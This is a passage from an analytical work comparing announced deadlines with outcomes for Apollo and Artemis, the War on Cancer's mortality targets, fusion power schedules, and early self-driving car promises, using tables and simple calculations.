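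Problems with the lunar module put Apollo's deadline at risk in 1968. A crewed Saturn V flight was supposed to test the module in Earth orbit, but the module arrived at the launch site with so many faults that the test seemed likely to slip to February or March 1969. In August, Low proposed flying around the Moon without it, so that NASA could practice navigation and communications while Grumman finished its work. Apollo 8 did this in December. In the new schedule, managers planned internally for a landing in July or August 1969 and added a month to the date they would give the public, as Webb had done on a larger scale in 1961.

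### Three later promises

President George H. W. Bush announced the Space Exploration Initiative on July 20, 1989, the twentieth anniversary of the landing. He proposed a permanent return to the Moon and then a crewed journey to Mars, and in 1990 he gave 2019 as the date for Mars. In the 1989 speech, Bush said he was not proposing a ten-year plan like Apollo, because the country now had an opportunity rather than a crisis. NASA's planning study that autumn implied a cost of around $500 billion over 20 to 30 years. Congress removed the initiative's funding from the first budget that included it, and Bill Clinton's administration dropped the plan.

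In January 2004 President George W. Bush promised to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020, in a program that NASA named Constellation. He asked for $12 billion over five years, with $11 billion to come from other NASA work. NASA estimated in 2005 that reaching the first landing would cost $104 billion. In 2009 a review committee led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine reported that, on the existing budget, the heavy rocket would not be ready until the late 2020s and there would be no money to develop a lander until well into the 2030s. President Barack Obama proposed cancelling Constellation in 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion. Congress agreed but kept the Orion crew capsule and ordered a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System.

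Artemis got an earlier deadline without a budget increase like Apollo's. In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence directed NASA to land astronauts on the Moon by 2024, four years earlier than the agency had planned. CBS News' *Apollo 11*, published that year, reported that the administration asked for an extra $1.6 billion to start, which brought the 2020 request to $22.6 billion. That was an increase of about 8%, compared with the 89% that Apollo received in its first year. NASA later estimated that the first landing would cost $28 billion through 2025. For 2021 it requested $3.4 billion for landers, and Congress provided $850 million.

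| Program | Announced | Promise | Money sought or estimated | Money provided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | May 1961 | Landing by the end of 1969 | Over $20 billion | $25.8 billion | On time |
| Space Exploration Initiative | July 1989 | Return to the Moon, undated; Mars by 2019 | About $500 billion over 20–30 years | Almost none | Abandoned |
| Constellation | January 2004 | Landing by 2020 | $104 billion to the first landing; $12 billion requested over five years | About $9 billion by 2010 | Abandoned |
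| Artemis | March 2019 | Landing by 2024 | $28 billion through 2025 | A quarter of the 2021 lander request | Late |

Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 and returned them safely. On February 27, a few weeks before that launch, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that Artemis III, planned as a Moon landing in 2027, would no longer land. NASA redefined the mission as a test in Earth orbit, in which Orion will dock with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building, and moved the landing to Artemis IV in 2028.

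The target date for the new test has also changed. Isaacman gave mid-2027 in February, and *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* reports that he gave late 2027 at a congressional hearing in April. By October 23 officials were again saying that a mid-2027 launch was on track, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026) reported the same day that NASA had still not announced a firm launch date. NASA has also not chosen which of the two landers to use for the first landing, and CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that it will wait for testing to show which is better.

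### Which explanation survives?

Of the four programs, only Apollo succeeded, and it had the advantage on nearly every factor that might explain why. Counting successes and failures therefore cannot show which factors mattered. The details of each program are more informative.

Lack of money is enough to explain why the programs announced in 1989 and 2004 failed. Congress never paid for the Space Exploration Initiative, and Constellation received a small fraction of what its own plan required. Artemis was better funded, but still far below Apollo's level. CBS News put spending on Orion and the Space Launch System between 2005 and 2019 at about $36 billion, while Dreier's total for Apollo is $298 billion in 2024 prices. Adjusting the Artemis figure for inflation would still leave a very large gap. But the lunar module shows that past a certain point, more money could not speed Apollo up. Apollo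 needed the money to meet its deadline, but money would not have been enough without the slack in its schedule.

Apollo got its money because of rivalry with the Soviet Union. In a White House meeting taped in November 1962, Kennedy told Webb that beating the Soviets was the only justification for spending so much so fast, adding, "I'm not that interested in space." The rivalry did not hold steady, though. Kennedy proposed a joint lunar mission to the Soviets at the United Nations in September 1963. Two months later the Senate cut $612 million from NASA's request, and White House budget staff were drafting a paper on whether to back away from the landing goal. The Soviet leadership did not approve a landing program of its own until 1964. Rivalry with China has not brought an Apollo-sized budget, although China plans to land astronauts by 2030 and Pence cited Chinese ambitions when he set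 the 2024 date.

Continuity between presidents mattered most to Apollo in 1963, and it came about by chance. After Kennedy's assassination, the landing became in part a memorial to him, and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, had run the review that recommended it. Richard Nixon took office six months before the landing, after Apollo 8 had orbited the Moon. The Space Exploration Initiative and Constellation both ended after the White House changed parties, which is some evidence that continuity matters, but both had funding problems before they were cancelled. Congress refused to fund the first while George H. W. Bush was still president, and the Augustine committee found the second unaffordable before Obama cancelled it. Artemis survived the changes from Trump to Joe Biden and back to Trump, but continuity was not enough to meet its 2024 deadline.

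The remaining explanation is that Kennedy picked a goal engineers already thought feasible. This distinguishes Apollo from later programs better if it refers to the date rather than the landing itself, since everyone knew after 1969 that people could land on the Moon. Low's group gave its range of dates before the politicians chose a deadline, and Webb then persuaded the White House to choose a later one than it wanted. In 2019, the White House instead made NASA's target date for a landing earlier, moving it from 2028 to 2024.

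NASA allowed less time to build the first Artemis lander than Apollo's had taken. It chose Grumman to build the lunar module in November 1962, and a module fit to land was ready 80 months later. It chose SpaceX to build the Artemis lander in April 2021, less than four years before the end of 2024. If that lander also took 80 months, it would be ready in December 2027. SpaceX's design must also refuel in Earth orbit before it leaves for the Moon, which Apollo's did not have to do. Anyone who checked Apollo's schedule in 2021 could have ruled out a 2024 landing and estimated a date close to the one NASA now gives.

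That date is early 2028, which NASA says has been its target since mid-2025. The schedule has little slack. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* reports that NASA's inspector general concluded in April 2026 that the lunar spacesuits might not be ready until 2031, although their maker, Axiom, says it will have them for a 2028 landing. The docking test has not flown yet, and all three NASA projects with reset dates in the previous chapter missed their new dates too. A crewed landing by the end of 2028 is possible but less likely than not.

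## What did the War on Cancer promise, and what came of it?

Less than five months after Apollo 11 landed, campaigners asked for a similar effort against cancer. In December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, a lobbying group, told President Nixon in the headline of a Washington Post advertisement that he could cure the disease. "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" the committee asked, referring to July 1976, six and a half years away. It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, who thought the country was close to a cure and lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into the Moon landing.

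The committee itself reported that drugs could cure only four of about 200 types of cancer and bring temporary remission in another 17. Curing the rest would require many breakthroughs, whereas NASA's engineers had judged in 1961 that a moon landing required none.

The 1976 date came from people who had no power to meet it, so it was not an announced commitment, but it helped start a political campaign that led to one.

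### What Congress agreed to in 1971

Nixon asked for an extra $100 million for cancer research in January 1971, and senators introduced a Conquest of Cancer Act three days later, according to the chronology in *Cancer Crusade*. In May, Nixon launched what he called a "Presidential program for cancer cure". He signed the National Cancer Act on December 23.

The law was far more careful than the speeches. In *The National Cancer Act of 1971*, Congress set no date for a cure and no target for deaths. It found only that new scientific leads "may significantly advance the time" when better prevention and treatment would exist. What it offered was money and organization:

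- up to $1.5 billion for research over three years, rising from $400 million in the first to $600 million in the third, plus $90 million for cancer control programs
- authority to set up 15 new research and treatment centers
- a three-member President's Cancer Panel, which had to meet at least 12 times a year and report any delays to the president
- an annual progress report, with a plan for the next five years

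These are activity targets, and the sums were upper limits, since Congress votes on actual spending separately. At the signing, Nixon said Congress was committed to providing "whatever is necessary, for the conquest of cancer", according to an account of the Act's first 50 years by the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal cancer research agency. Read closely, that is still a promise of funds, but someone who had heard "cancer cure" in May could easily have taken it as a promise of a cure.

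In 1975, a year before the bicentennial, NCI director Frank Rauscher went back to the modest version of the goal, though later directors were bolder. The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* quotes Rauscher describing the Act's goal as "development and application of the means" to reduce cancer.

### Why the death rate needs adjusting for age

According to the advertisement, more than 318,000 Americans had died of cancer in the previous year. In 2024 there were 619,876 cancer deaths, nearly twice as many, because the population is now much larger and older, and cancer mostly kills older people. The risk of dying of cancer at a given age has fallen considerably.

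Age adjustment separates the effect of an aging population from changes in risk. Suppose that 20% of a country's people are old, and that each year cancer kills 1,000 of every 100,000 old people and 50 of every 100,000 younger ones. The overall rate is 240 per 100,000. If the old share rises to 30% while the risk at every age falls by a tenth, the overall rate still climbs to about 302. Statisticians avoid this by applying the new risks to the original mix of ages, which gives a rate of 216, a tenth lower than before.

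The same thing happens in real data. *Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's annual review, reports that the United States had 4,981 more cancer deaths in 2023 than in 2022, while the age-adjusted death rate fell by 1.5% (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026).

The cancer death rate also depends on the standard mix of ages used to adjust it. American statisticians now use the population of 2000, but older publications used an earlier one that gives less weight to old people. The 1995 rate is 209.9 per 100,000 on the current standard and 129.8 on the older one. Between 1980 and 1995 the rate rose slightly on the current standard and fell slightly on the older one. A forecaster therefore has to check which standard a target used before deciding whether anyone met it.

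The National Cancer Institute's *SEER Cancer Statistics Review 1975-2016* puts the cancer death rate, age-adjusted to the current standard population, at 207.0 per 100,000 people in 1980 and at its peak of 215.1 in 1991. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) reports a 34% fall from that peak by 2023. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) gives a final federal figure of 139.4 for 2024, down 1.7% from 2023 and about 35% below the peak.

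### Half by 2000

NCI made the first dated federal promise about cancer itself. By January 1984, it had adopted a goal of halving cancer mortality by 2000, as The Cancer Letter's *NCI Committed To 50 Percent Mortality Reduction By 2000* reported. The target was about 103 deaths per 100,000, half the 1980 rate.

This was a serious plan by the standards of such goals. NCI expected half of the reduction to come from prevention and screening and half from treatment, according to *The Next Fifteen Years*, published by the Association of Community Cancer Centers. NCI attached measurable indicators to each part and estimated that the goal would cost nearly $1.5 billion in fiscal 1986 and more than $2 billion in 1990, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Details How Year 2000 Goal Can Be Reached*.

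The cancer death rate had risen for most of the century and was 2% higher in 1984 than in 1980. To reach half its 1980 level by 2000, it would have had to stop rising at once and then fall by more than 4% a year for 16 years. In 2000 the rate was 198.8, which was 4% below its 1980 level. It has still not halved. At the recent pace of decline, about 1.5% a year, it would reach the target around 2044.

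The government also had a much easier goal for 2000. Healthy People 2000, a set of national health objectives, included a target of 130 cancer deaths per 100,000 people, and federal health officials declared it met in 1995, five years early. The figure matches the older age standard, on which the rate was 135.0 in 1990, so the target required a fall of about 4% from that year. Halving the 1980 rate on the same standard would have meant reaching 66.

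### An end to cancer deaths by 2015

In February 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, the new NCI director, told the institute's advisory board that his goal was to "eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015" (The Cancer Letter, *NCI Director Sets A Goal*, 2003). Von Eschenbach (2003) said "We will not fail!" in a budget message that October.

Nothing in the record supported that date. The death rate had fallen by 1.0% in 2002, about the same pace as its average since 1991, and the goal required it to fall to nearly zero within 12 years. Scientists had little reason to object in public, since many of them depended on NCI for grants. The Cancer Letter's *AACR Thanks NCI For Funds, Provides Platform For Von Eschenbach's 2015 Goal* (2003) called the goal controversial, but reported that the American Association for Cancer Research gave von Eschenbach a sympathetic setting to defend it, at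 a meeting where its officials thanked him for a $2 million subsidy.

Von Eschenbach then softened the goal. He told an audience at UC Davis that he was not promising to "cure" cancer, and by January 2006, in the National Cancer Institute's *A Glimpse of Things to Come*, he described the commitment behind the goal as a pledge "to accelerate the pace of progress". That is a target for activity, and almost any result would satisfy it. The death rate fell by 17% between 2003 and 2015, to 158.7, which was real progress but only about a sixth of what he had first announced.

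### Half by 2047

In February 2022, President Joe Biden relaunched the Cancer Moonshot, which he had led as vice president. The White House's *President Biden Reignites Cancer Moonshot to End Cancer as We Know It* (2022) set a goal of cutting the death rate by at least 50% over 25 years. LAist (2022) quotes the fuller wording, "today's age-adjusted death rate from cancer", which gives a specific measure and baseline that make the goal easy to score. The other goal, a better experience for people living with cancer, is nearly impossible to check.

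Halving the cancer death rate in 25 years requires a fall of 2.7% a year. Siegel and colleagues put the average decline over the past decade at 1.5% a year. If that continues, the rate will be about 31% lower in 2047 and will not halve until about 2068. The rate fell by 1.5% and 1.7% in the two most recent years of final data, so meeting the goal now requires a fall of about 2.8% a year.

Death rates for individual cancers can fall faster. The lung cancer death rate among men fell by 4.7% a year over the past decade. But the death rate for all cancers combined has not sustained a decline near 2.7% a year at any time since 1975, so the Moonshot goal depends on an acceleration that has not yet happened.

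The table compares each promise with the death rate per 100,000, on the current age standard.

| Promise | Due | Rate needed | Actual rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners, 1969: conquer cancer | 1976 | Near zero | 203 (average for 1975–79) | Never a government commitment |
| Congress, 1971: fund and organize research | No date for the disease | None | – | No disease target to miss |
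| NCI, 1984: halve the 1980 rate | 2000 | 103 | 199 | Late |
| NCI, 2003: end suffering and death from cancer | 2015 | Near zero | 159 | Redefined |
| White House, 2022: halve the rate | 2047 | About 72 | 139 (in 2024) | Not yet due |

### Why the death rate fell

Siegel and colleagues estimate that the decline in cancer mortality since 1991 has prevented 4.8 million deaths, about two-thirds of them among men. They compare actual deaths with the number expected if the risk at each age had stayed at its peak. This comparison measures the size of the decline but can't show what caused it. They name less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment as the main causes, and the importance of each varies by cancer.

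The decline in smoking explains much of the decline in lung cancer, which kills more Americans than any other cancer. Adult smoking fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023, and the lung cancer death rate among men has dropped by 62% since 1990. Comparing new cases with deaths gives a rough idea of how much earlier detection and treatment also contributed. Over the past decade, new cases among men fell by 3.0% a year and deaths by 4.7%, so fewer cases account for about two-thirds of the decline in deaths. Among women, new cases fell by 1.3% a year and deaths by 3.5%, so earlier detection and treatment account for more than half.

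The breast cancer death rate fell by 44% between 1989 and 2023, and Siegel and colleagues cite a study that attributes three-quarters of the decline to treatment and the rest to screening. Another study they cite estimates that, across all cancers, better survival at each stage of disease prevented nearly 174,000 deaths from 2010 through 2019, or about 17,000 a year. Cancer was killing roughly 600,000 people a year during that period.

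Some cancers have gone the other way. Deaths from cancer of the uterine body have been rising for 26 years.

### The argument over failure

In 1986 the biostatistician John Bailar and his colleague Elaine Smith argued that the country was losing the war on cancer, citing an age-adjusted death rate that was still rising. They wanted research to shift from treatment toward prevention. In *Cancer Undefeated*, Bailar and Heather Gornik (1997) found that the rate had fallen by only 1.0% from 1991 to 1994. They attributed the changes mainly to fewer people getting certain cancers and to earlier detection, and called the effect of new treatments "largely disappointing".

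CancerNetwork's *Overall US Cancer Mortality Rate Falls for the First Time* puts the total cancer death rate, on the older age standard, at 129.9 in 1970 and 129.8 in 1995. Over those years the lung cancer rate rose by 39%, while the rate for all other cancers combined fell by 11%. Defenders could cite that fall as progress, but lung cancer is largely preventable, so its rise also supports Bailar's case that research had neglected prevention.

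Defenders of the War on Cancer usually cite five-year survival. The share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, compared with similar people in the general population, rose from 49% in the mid-1970s to 70% for those diagnosed from 2015 to 2021. But survival can improve without anyone living longer. A man who dies of cancer at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if a screening test found it at 64, but not if doctors found it at 67. For this reason, the American Cancer Society calls death rates the best measure of progress.

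Some survival gains are hard to explain that way. Five-year survival with chronic myeloid leukemia went from 22% to 70% after researchers developed drugs that block the enzymes driving it. Siegel and colleagues credit decades of basic research into how cancers grow for gains like these. This link is the strongest argument for the money spent since 1971. Rauscher, quoted by the Cancer History Project, claimed more broadly that the Act had brought "major lasting accomplishments", including greater public awareness of causes and prevention.

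Bailar was right about the evidence he had. By 1997 the cancer death rate was only 5% below its peak. It has fallen by almost another third since then, and treatment contributed much more than he expected. But the decline does not show what the National Cancer Act achieved, because smoking was already a public health concern before 1971, other funders also paid for research, and we can't observe what would have happened without the Act.

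### Promising research and promising a result

Congress could deliver the money, centers and reports it promised in 1971 because it controlled them. The NCI directors promised a result that depended on discoveries nobody had yet made and on the behavior of millions of smokers and patients. The cancer death rate did not peak until twenty years after the Act, so anyone who took the funding as evidence that the rate would soon fall was wrong, although the research later helped to lower it.

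A discovery also has to reach patients. The Act created the President's Cancer Panel to watch for delays. In a report published by the National Cancer Institute, the panel found a "persistent disconnect" between research and the delivery of care. For example, Siegel and colleagues report that screening with low-dose scans cuts the odds of dying of lung cancer by 16% to 24% among people at high risk, but in 2022 only 18% of those eligible had been screened in the past year.

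## Why have fusion power dates kept slipping?

Physicists and governments have set dates for fusion power since 1955, but as of December 2026 no fusion plant supplies electricity to any grid. Supporters of fusion usually blame a shortage of money, while skeptics blame the physics.

### What net energy means

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so a machine has to heat the fuel to about 100 million degrees and keep it dense enough for long enough that many of them fuse. Q is the ratio of fusion energy released to heating energy put into the fuel, and researchers call a result above 1 net energy.

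Net electricity is much harder to achieve than net fusion power, because the equipment that heats the fuel wastes power and a plant can turn only part of its heat into electricity. ITER, the international reactor under construction in southern France, is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a ratio (Q) of 10, but it will not generate electricity.

- It would have 550 megawatts of heat in all and, at 40% efficiency, would make 220 megawatts of electricity.
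- If its heaters were also 40% efficient, they would draw 125 megawatts to deliver their 50.
- If magnets, pumps and cooling took another 50, the plant would have 45 megawatts left to sell.

With a Q of 1, the same plant would make 40 megawatts and use 175. It would need a Q of nearly 8 to power itself.

### Two decades, five budgets and an Act of Congress

The best-known early date came from the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, quotes him as saying that "a method will be found" for the controlled release of fusion energy "within the next two decades". TIME reported this as a prediction of useful electric power by 1975, which is a bigger claim. Bhabha insisted that he was being conservative. When asked a couple of years later how long it would take, he answered "twenty minus two", according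 to Modern Power Systems. He was predicting what the world's scientists would do, so this was not an announced commitment.

The US government published a far more careful schedule in July 1976, through the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the forerunner of the Department of Energy. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) describes five levels of funding and when each might produce a demonstration reactor, the last step before commercial plants. ERDA would not commit to one date because other people would decide its budget.

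| Path | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at a level set arbitrarily | Perhaps never | – |
| II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

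Each line gives the date by which ERDA expected a reactor if Congress funded that path. If Congress didn't fund it, nobody can score the forecast as right or wrong. The overall chance of meeting a date also depends on the chance of funding. If there was a 30% chance that Congress would fund path III, and a 50% chance of meeting the 1998 date with funding and almost none without it, the chance of a reactor by 1998 was about 15%, while a reader who remembered only the date would have assumed 50%.

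For path III, ERDA's estimated date depended on research results as well as funding. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot fuel with magnets, might lead to a demonstration reactor by 1995 if the results were good, but not until 2005 if they were poor.

Four years later Congress dropped the conditions. The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* set up an accelerated program leading to a working demonstration plant "before the end of the twentieth century". The goals in the U.S. Code (2010) also include an engineering test device by 1990. *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (Physics Today, 1980) reports that the Department of Energy had argued against an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious. In his signing statement (1980), President Jimmy Carter nonetheless cited "considerable confidence" that scientists could achieve controlled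 fusion.

The commitment weakened within six years. The department's Office of Energy Research (1985) described fusion as a "future energy option". The department's advisory board, ERAB (1986), observed that the program plan did not explicitly extend to a prototype demonstration plant. The United States built neither the 1990 device nor the plant, so the goal counts as abandoned.

### Did the money fail to come?

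Funding did fall far short of ERDA's plans. Spending roughly followed path II until about 1980, then fell behind. The magnetic fusion budget peaked in 1984 at about $470 million, or roughly $320 million in 1978 prices. ERDA had estimated that year's cost at $413 million for path II and $648 million for path III. By 1990 the budget was down to about $180 million in 1978 prices, compared with planned spending of $613 million for path II and $746 million for path III. On that record, the program never had the funding planned for a demonstration reactor in 1998.

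Budget cuts directly caused some of the delay. ERDA's schedule included a large "mirror" machine, which holds the fuel in a straight magnetic field instead of a ring-shaped one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built an enlarged version for about $370 million. The Department of Energy shut it down in 1986, the day after its dedication ceremony, before anyone had run an experiment on it.

But the government did pay for the machine at the center of the 1976 plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton. ERDA scheduled it for mid-1981 and it started in December 1982, an ordinary delay for a large project. More seriously, its builders hoped to reach a Q of about 1, but it reached only about 0.3, in 1994. The Joint European Torus, a larger tokamak in England, reached 0.67 in 1997, which is still the record for magnetic fusion.

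So even full funding would probably not have delivered path III on time. ERDA had assumed that a larger tokamak would follow by 1985 and that an experimental reactor would make net electricity in the early 1990s. The Princeton results suggest that the larger tokamak would have disappointed too. The funding and physics explanations are also hard to separate, because physics results affect budgets. Legislators are less willing to pay for the next machine when the last one underperforms, and a smaller budget then delays the results that might have persuaded them. Falling oil prices in the 1980s, which were unrelated to the physics, also reduced political support for the budget.

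### ITER and the National Ignition Facility

Two projects that governments did pay for make a better test. ITER has seven members (the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea), and each supplies components as well as cash. The members replaced a 1998 design they found too expensive with one at about half the cost. They have kept paying since they signed the construction agreement in 2006, but the start date has still moved three times.

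| Schedule set in | Start of operation | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

Over 18 years of work, ITER's start date moved back by 18 years, so a constant forecast of "about ten more years" would have matched the official schedule. The date for experiments with deuterium and tritium, which ITER needs to reach its Q of 10, moved from 2027 to 2035 and then to 2039. The 2034 milestone also differs from the earlier ones. The old schedules began with a short, low-power test, while the new one skips this and starts research with a more complete machine.

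Costs have risen as the schedule has slipped. The European Court of Auditors warned in October 2025 that the estimated cost of Europe's share had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, according to Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*.

ITER's delays have come from construction problems. Parts from different countries did not fit together as the drawings required, engineers found corrosion cracks in cooling pipes, French regulators held up assembly, and the pandemic closed factories. These are ordinary problems for a very large construction project with seven owners, and none is specific to fusion. ITER has not yet tested its physics because it has never held a plasma, the hot ionized gas in which fusion happens. Its delays are therefore not proof that fusion physics is harder than expected, though they are often cited as such.

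Assembly is now going better. ITER installed the sixth of the reactor chamber's nine sections in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that ITER placed the seventh on November 25–26 and that the last two are due by the second quarter of 2027. That is six months ahead of a schedule that is only two years old and already includes a nine-year delay.

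The National Ignition Facility at Livermore is the clearer example of difficult physics. It fires 192 laser beams at a tiny gold cylinder, producing X-rays that crush a capsule of fuel inside. The government built it mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them, so its budget did not depend on the prospects for fusion power. Livermore finished it in 2009 and aimed to reach ignition, where fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver, by the end of September 2012.

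Computer models predicted that the National Ignition Facility's laser would ignite fusion fuel, but in 2012 the fuel released well under 1% of the laser energy. The capsules imploded less evenly than the models had assumed, and shell material mixed into the fuel and cooled it. With the laser already built, researchers spent the next ten years mostly improving the capsules, the cylinders that held them and the timing of the pulse. On December 5, 2022, they put in 2.05 megajoules of laser energy and got 3.15 megajoules out, a gain of about 1.5. In April 2025 they got 8.6 megajoules from a similar pulse.

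The 2022 shot met the goal about ten years late, and it produced net energy only in the narrow sense that the fuel released more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. The facility took about 300 megajoules from the grid to fire the lasers, roughly a hundred times what the fuel released. The physics result was real, but Livermore had not been trying to build a power plant and was far from having one, although newspapers reported a breakthrough in clean energy.

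Fusion projects have missed their dates for different reasons. The United States never built its planned demonstration plant because the program lacked money, the National Ignition Facility reached ignition about a decade late because the physics was difficult, and construction and management problems caused most of ITER's delay. Full funding therefore removes only one of three causes of delay.

European officials now seem more careful about what they promise. On December 2, 2026, the European Commission announced a fusion strategy with a deadline of 2034. Feore reports that this is the deadline for putting rules, industrial support and finance in place so that companies can build plants. The Commission set no date for generating electricity.

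### What private companies promise

Private companies have set much earlier dates than governments. Helion, a startup in Washington state, said in 2021 that its prototype, Polaris, could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with power from a commercial plant, later named Orion, starting in 2028. Nearly every other fusion developer was aiming for the 2030s or later.

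*Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that both goals have since changed. Helion's goal for Polaris is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy become electricity, however much the machine consumes. Helion explained that "net electricity" was poorly defined in the industry, though the term is commonly used. The company also removed from its website the prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. It now promises there that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028", without defining the phrase.

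Helion no longer clearly promises that its Orion plant will supply any electricity in 2028. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, said the company's contract with Microsoft requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year, but it is unclear whether that includes supplying power. A plant could perhaps meet those requirements while drawing more electricity than it makes. Siebens also said this summer that there was "no universe" in which Orion would reach full operation in 2028. Reaching full power in 2029 would not by itself break the original promise, because Helion had always allowed for a ramp-up period before the plant reached its full 50 megawatts.

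Physicists have also questioned whether Helion's approach can work. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude". Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, doubts that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than its electrons in a power plant, as Helion's design requires. Helion says it recovers electrical energy far more efficiently than past machines and can do so before the fuel cools. Outsiders have little information to check this, because Helion shares less of its research than its competitors do.

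Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is building SPARC near Boston. SPARC is a compact version of the familiar tokamak design, with unusually strong magnets. The company first aimed to run it in 2025, but by January 2026 it expected first plasma in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). SPARC was about 80% built this summer, and construction was due to finish in early to mid-2027, according to Fusion Energy Base. The planned seven years from the company's founding to SPARC's first run have therefore become at least nine. That overrun of at least 29% is close to the 24% median for the missile programs that Voth and colleagues studied.

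SPARC also has room for error in its physics. The company predicts a Q above 10 and needs only 1 to claim net energy. Phil Snyder, a company executive, said "we have some margin" in Shankland (2026), *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, which the company published. Outside experts who reviewed the design worried most about the magnets, and the company says it has now tested 13 of the large ones, with consistent results. Finishing in mid-2027 would leave only about six months to start the machine, so first plasma by the end of that year seems about as likely as not. Net energy would come later, after a gradual increase in power.

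Commonwealth Fusion Systems' first power plant, ARC, is due to deliver about 400 megawatts to the grid in Virginia in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). ARC's design depends on results from SPARC, so a delay to SPARC is likely to delay ARC.

| Promise | First date | Position in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
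| Helion: net electricity from Polaris | 2024 | Goal is now some electricity from fusion | Redefined |
| Helion: electricity for Microsoft | 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest | Redefined |
| Commonwealth Fusion: SPARC running | 2025 | First plasma expected in 2027 | Late |
| Commonwealth Fusion: ARC supplying power | Early 2030s | Date unchanged | Not yet due |

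### What lateness costs

A contract with a customer is better evidence that a company believes its own deadline when missing that deadline would cost it more money. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, said in 2023 that the company would pay financial penalties if it failed to deliver to Microsoft, but neither company has published the amount. Ecoticias reports that the Italian energy company Eni agreed in 2025 to buy more than $1 billion of electricity from Commonwealth Fusion's ARC plant. The terms for late delivery in that deal are not public either.

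Lost sales are easier to estimate than the undisclosed penalty. If Orion ran at 50 megawatts for 90% of the year and sold its power at $100 per megawatt-hour, both generous assumptions, it would earn about $39 million a year. At the same price and running time, ARC would earn about $315 million. Investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion this year, after it had promised to sell fusion power years before its competitors. Unless the penalty is very large, Helion had much more to gain from announcing an early date than to lose by missing it.

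The customers risk little, because under an ordinary power purchase agreement they pay for electricity only when it is delivered. Microsoft's signature is therefore weak evidence that its engineers expected power in 2028. The investors who have put $4 billion into Commonwealth Fusion have much more at stake and have reason to examine SPARC closely, but they can profit even if ARC is several years late.

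## Why were self-driving car dates missed, and what has arrived since?

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in 15 American cities, whereas no fusion company has sold electricity yet. The taxis arrived years after the dates companies had announced, and most of those companies had no part in launching them.

### Six promises

| Speaker and date | Promise | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
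| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | People could "count on one hand the number of years" until they rode in one | 2017 | Driverless rides opened to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | Late |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan, August 2013 | "Multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" | 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance that needs an attentive driver | Redefined |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" taxi with no steering wheel | 2021 | No such taxi; Ford's self-driving partner closed in 2022 | Abandoned |
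| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | No such drive by that date | Late |
| General Motors executives, November 2017 | "Commercial launch at scale" in big cities, with no backup driver | 2019 | First paid driverless ride in June 2022; business closed in December 2024 | Abandoned |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | "Over a million robo taxis on the road" | 2020 | None in 2020; a small supervised service from 2025 | Late |

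Brin, a co-founder of Google, made his forecast when California's governor signed a law on testing self-driving cars, according to Mountain View Voice (2012). Google's project later became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Brin forecast five years, but it took eight, an overrun of 60%. Four of the 18 missile programs that Voth and colleagues studied had larger overruns.

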